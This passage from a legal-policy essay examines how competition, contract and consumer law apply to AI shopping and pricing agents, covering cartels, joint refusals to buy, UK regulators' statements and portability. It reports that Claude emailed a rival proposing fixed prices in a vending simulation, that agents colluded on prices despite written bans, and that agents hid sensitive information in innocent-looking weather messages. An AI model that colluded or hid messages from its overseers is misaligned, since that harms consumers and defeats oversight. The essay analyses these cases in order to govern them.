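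A duty of loyalty is only useful if someone can detect a breach. Stocker and Lehr conclude that governance will depend on measuring how agents behave. An auditor could adapt the method of the mock-shop experiments by sending an agent the same request thousands of times and randomly varying which seller pays a commission. If the agent picks the paying seller more often, the commission must be the cause. The auditor would need the operator to cooperate, since a seller's commission normally appears in a contract and not on a web page.

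### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that each of these requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. The actors don't have to put the agreement in writing or even meet. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors then imposed similar restrictions, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed to act together.

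Parallel conduct alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Claimants need additional evidence, which US lawyers call "plus factors".

EU law covers more because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty applies to "concerted practices" as well as agreements between undertakings, meaning anyone who carries on a business. Companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they promise each other nothing. They may still watch their rivals' prices and respond intelligently, as long as they don't use direct or indirect contact to reduce uncertainty about each other's conduct. The UK's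 equivalent, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, also covers agreements and concerted practices.

Suppose one rental company tells another on Monday that it will charge $400 from Friday. The second company doesn't reply, and on Friday it charges $400 too. In the US, lawyers would argue about whether the second company's silence and new price amounted to an agreement. In the EU, a single contact like this can be a concerted practice, and the authorities may presume that the second company used what it heard.

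### Applying the test to selling agents

Selling agents that fix prices by messaging each other most closely resemble an ordinary cartel. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude emailed a competitor to propose standard prices. If the competitor had accepted, two programs would have made an agreement that no person had approved. If it had ignored the email, there would have been no agreement under the Sherman Act, but the US Federal Trade Commission has used a different statute to act against unaccepted invitations to collude.

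Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion "requires human participation as well" and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. A reader replying to his article asked about companies that tell their agents only to maximise profit, after which the agents talk to one another and stop competing. Under contract law, a company is bound by a sale that its agent made without anyone's knowledge, so it would be odd if the company could disown that agent's promise to keep prices high. I expect courts to hold the company responsible in a civil case, at least if it gave the agent power to set prices and to write to competitors. A criminal conviction would be harder because prosecutors normally have to prove what a person intended.

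The EU's top court dealt with a human version of this problem in *VM Remonts* (2016). Three companies bidding for a Latvian school catering contract had used the same outside consultant, who prepared one bid by reference to another. The court held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, knew of the collusion, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Given the published experiments on language models and price fixing, a seller would struggle to argue that collusion by its AI agent was unforeseeable.

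Tacit learning is the hardest case for competition law. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high by reacting to each other's prices, which companies are free to do. US lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether this could ever be illegal. One objection is that a court can't sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors when it sets a price. This objection is less persuasive for software, because a court could order a company to remove a particular rule, such as one that punishes a rival's price cut. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms with such properties, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. A language model, however, has no identifiable line of code that a court could order a company to remove.

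According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK regulator may be able to use a market investigation to remedy harm from coordination without proving that companies reached a common understanding. The remedies address future conduct rather than punish past conduct, so they suit cases where nobody broke a rule.

Sellers that share a model are also unlikely to have agreed to anything. Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at $3.00, but if five rental companies independently bought the same model, they would have chosen the same supplier without agreeing on prices. That changes if the model also receives the companies' private data. According to the CMA advice, a company may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that a pricing recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it.

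Hovenkamp thinks US law can do most where there is a common operator. Some judges have hesitated because pricing software is a tool and doesn't take part in the market. He replies that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it. Courts already recognise "hub-and-spoke" cartels, in which each member deals only with a central manager. An operator that only collects the members' prices and sends back totals is running an information exchange, which is often lawful. If each member also commits to charging the price the operator recommends, they have formed a cartel.

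Tenants accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large landlords, of crossing that line. A federal court let their claims go ahead in 2023, and the Justice Department later obtained a court-enforceable settlement with the company. In July 2026 the department reached another settlement, with the property manager Willow Bridge, which bars landlords even from exchanging sensitive price information when they are in a position to discuss prices.

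In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used similar software. The hotels usually followed the software's recommendations and could let it upload prices automatically, but they were free to refuse. Hovenkamp thinks the decision was wrong. The outcome may have differed partly because the hotel guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another by the time of the appeal, and did not allege that the software pooled confidential data.

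California has since prohibited distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. Hovenkamp believes this would have changed the result in *Gibson*. I am less sure, since hotels that can reject a recommendation have a good argument that nobody coerced them.

EU law may reach further in these cases. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about limiting online discounts to 3 percent, then built the limit into its software. Agencies that knew about the message and didn't object could be taken to have joined in. Under that approach, a seller that learns its pricing tool will keep everyone's prices up could be treated as taking part if it does nothing, even if it never agreed to the plan.

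### Buying together and refusing together

Businesses that secretly agree on what to pay suppliers form a buyer cartel, which is as illegal as a seller cartel. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the US Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to sugar refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for beets. The growers were entitled to competition among their buyers even though consumers were not the ones harmed.

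Competition law usually treats joint purchasing, where buyers openly negotiate as a group, more leniently. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, it matters whether the supplier knows it is negotiating with a group. Buyers who fix a price among themselves and then approach the supplier separately look like a cartel. A group that bargains openly may even threaten to stop ordering temporarily, which the Commission regards as a normal part of bargaining. A purchasing group is unlikely to have harmful market power if its members' combined market share is at most 15 percent both where they buy and where they sell. Larger groups aren't automatically illegal, but they must consider their effects on competition more carefully.

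A group of that size could achieve little by refusing. In the example with 100 buyers, 15 refusals would lower the price from $10 to $9.10 at best, if the seller had to charge everyone the same price. Lowering it to $6 would take 67 buyers, which is far above the threshold.

EU and UK cartel rules apply to businesses ("undertakings"), not to people buying for their own households. Seventy neighbours may therefore agree to refuse a rental company's price without breaking these rules. The company that operates their AI agents is a business, so the rules could apply if it makes an agreement with another operator or with a seller.

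US law has no such clear exemption for households. Courts judge most purchasing groups by their effects. They once condemned group boycotts almost automatically, but *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) limited this mainly to cases where the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The purpose of a boycott can still decide a case. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price fixing, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence.

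The US Constitution protects nonviolent political boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality, including desegregated public facilities and the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued and won more than $1 million in a state court. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment protects the nonviolent parts of such a boycott, including speeches and efforts to persuade others to join, but not violence or threats of violence.

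When the court later ruled against the Washington lawyers, it distinguished them from the Mississippi boycotters, who had wanted equal rights and no special economic advantage. Under this distinction, a refusal to rent cars from a company that mistreats its workers belongs with the boycott in *Claiborne*. Households that refuse to pay more than $6 are harder to classify, because they want a financial advantage, as the lawyers did, but don't compete with one another to sell anything. The court in *Claiborne* also emphasised people's own choice to take part, so an operator that imposed a political boycott on users who hadn't asked for it would have a weaker claim to speak for them.

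### One operator and seventy agents

In the example with 100 buyers, suppose one operator serves 70 of them and tells their agents to refuse the $10 product until the price falls to $6.

Under contract law, the operator may not have permission to make its agents refuse a purchase jointly. If a user's mandate is to buy the product for less than $12, an agent that refuses it at $10 has disobeyed her. If the refusal fails, she has a claim for the $2 she would have gained, and all 70 users together lose $140. The operator could avoid this by asking users in plain terms to agree to joint refusals. Under UK consumer law, it should also make clear what they might lose.

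If an operator owed a duty of loyalty to each user separately, it would have no reason to include any particular one of the 70 users in the refusal, since 67 refusals are enough. A loyalty duty that allows joint refusals would have to let the operator serve the users as a group, provided that they had agreed to it. Similarly, US unions must represent all the workers fairly but can accept a compromise that some of them dislike.

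Whether the refusal breaks competition law depends on who decided on it and why. The table gives a likely first assessment and assumes that users are households unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides alone | Probably lawful hard bargaining | Outside the cartel rules; possible abuse if the operator is dominant |
| Users agree to refuse together through the operator | An agreement, probably judged by its effects | Households are outside the cartel rules |
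| Two rival operators agree to refuse | Serious risk of illegality | Serious risk of illegality |
| The users are competing businesses | Lawful joint purchasing or a buyer cartel, depending on how they do it | The same, with less concern at shares up to 15 percent |
| A rival seller pays for the refusal | An agreement judged by its effects | An agreement between businesses; hiding the payment may also mislead users |
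| Users choose a peaceful political boycott | Strong First Amendment protection | Households are outside the cartel rules |

The best US precedent for the operator that decides alone may be *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984). Blue Shield, which covered most privately insured people in Massachusetts, refused to deal with doctors who charged patients more than the insurer paid. A federal appeals court allowed this, reasoning that an insurer bargaining over the price of care acts much like a buyer, and that even a powerful buyer may bargain for a low price. But an operator spends its users' money, whereas Blue Shield spent its own, so a court might instead see the operator as the organiser of 70 separate buyers.

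US statutes largely exempt unions from antitrust law, so workers don't depend on such fine distinctions. Van Loo compares buying agents with unions to show that consumers lack organised help, but unions can strike in large part because of this exemption. Giving consumers the same exemption would protect refusals by households. It would also give a dominant operator a strong defence, so it would need limits, such as a ban on operators taking money from sellers.

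### What the UK's regulators have said

The CMA paper on collusion, published on 4 March 2026, adopts four scenarios from the scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Companies may use software to carry out an ordinary cartel, coordinate through a shared hub, use algorithms that respond predictably to one another, or deploy advanced systems that learn to coordinate by themselves. The CMA has already punished the first and simplest kind. In 2016, it found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the deal. It now offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones.

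Some of the paper's practical advice looks optimistic in light of the experimental results. It suggests that companies consider explicitly instructing language models that set prices not to collude, but the written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested had no reliable effect. It also cites Keppo and colleagues on the benefits of having more agents and more varied ones, although Lee's results give less reason to rely on variety. Its recommendation to test how a system responds to differently worded prompts seems more useful, given what Fish and colleagues found.

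Reading the agents' messages may not be enough either. The same paper describes research in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the regulators for financial services (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom). On 30 October 2026, the four published a joint statement about personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It sets out the regulators' current work, how they will collaborate, and how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents.

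The DRCF (2026) followed with a letter to ministers on 16 November, setting out what it expects of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement with regulators had not been "consistently early or open". He welcomes the letter but points out that the government has no comparable policy for agents that use public services.

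Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days later. The CMA (2026) said that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers after several weeks of discussions, and that it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The CMA did not say which terms had changed. Its general position is that the terms must match the marketing and "should not contain surprises" about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

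Agents that handle money may also need permission to operate. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investments. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others later, as they gain new functions. *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the regulator is also planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. A reliable record of delegated authority would help settle whether the traveller or the operator should pay for the $430 booking.

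None of these UK documents addresses buying agents that jointly refuse to deal with a seller. The regulators have focused on collusion among sellers, and nearly all of the evidence on collusion concerns sellers too.

### Access, portability and an off switch

A buying agent can do little for its user if shops block it. Van Loo describes how companies have used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help consumers. Block Party, for example, let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. It became popular but closed after losing its free access to Twitter. Van Loo proposes removing legal obstacles to such tools and, in some markets, requiring dominant companies to give them data. The European Law Institute's interim report likewise included a principle against obstructing digital assistants.

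The case for a right of access is strongest against a seller that can defeat the agents' refusal to buy by blocking them. Blocking works for such a seller because enough of the agents' users will visit it themselves. The right would not oblige the seller to lower its price, so the agents would still have to hold out for a lower one.

Sellers have reasonable objections, such as the security concerns that Amazon raised about Muse. A shop that lost advertising income might also raise its prices. A narrower right could apply only to dominant sellers and to agents that identify themselves and prove their users' consent. The seller could then block an agent for a demonstrated security problem, but not for choosing a cheaper product. It would probably also need a rule against charging agents more than people, since sellers could easily do so once agents identify themselves.

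Portability would let people take their preferences and history to another operator. *Agentic AI and consumers* treats portability as a condition for competitive markets, because an agent with detailed information about a household is hard to replace. It also proposes shared technical standards and secure digital identity, so that a new agent can prove its authority and work across different services.

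EU and UK data protection rules let people take with them the data they have provided, including a record of what they bought, but not what a company has inferred from that data, such as how much someone will pay to avoid a connecting flight. Those inferences may be the most valuable part of an agent's memory, but they are also the most dangerous to share, because a selling agent could use them to estimate the user's reservation price.

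Portability can both help and hurt joint refusals. If users could switch operators easily, an operator that secretly took a seller's commission to end a refusal would lose them faster. But impatient members could also leave more easily, and a seller that knows this may wait for them to do so.

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, law professors Bartholomew and Becher propose that every shopping agent also have an "off button" for purchasing decisions with personal, cultural or political meaning, such as choosing a gift or joining an economic boycott. They would combine it with portability and with standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Because the technology changes quickly, they also want any such law to expire after a set period unless lawmakers renew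 it.

An off button is worth having to stop an agent that is doing harm, and it costs the operator little, but it is poorly suited to a boycott. A consumer who wants to avoid one retailer would have to stop using the agent or remember to switch it off at the right moments, and the agent might reorder toothpaste from that retailer in between. A lasting instruction never to buy from a named seller would work better. The law could require every agent to accept such an instruction, follow it even when the seller is cheapest, and tell the consumer if the operator has overridden it.
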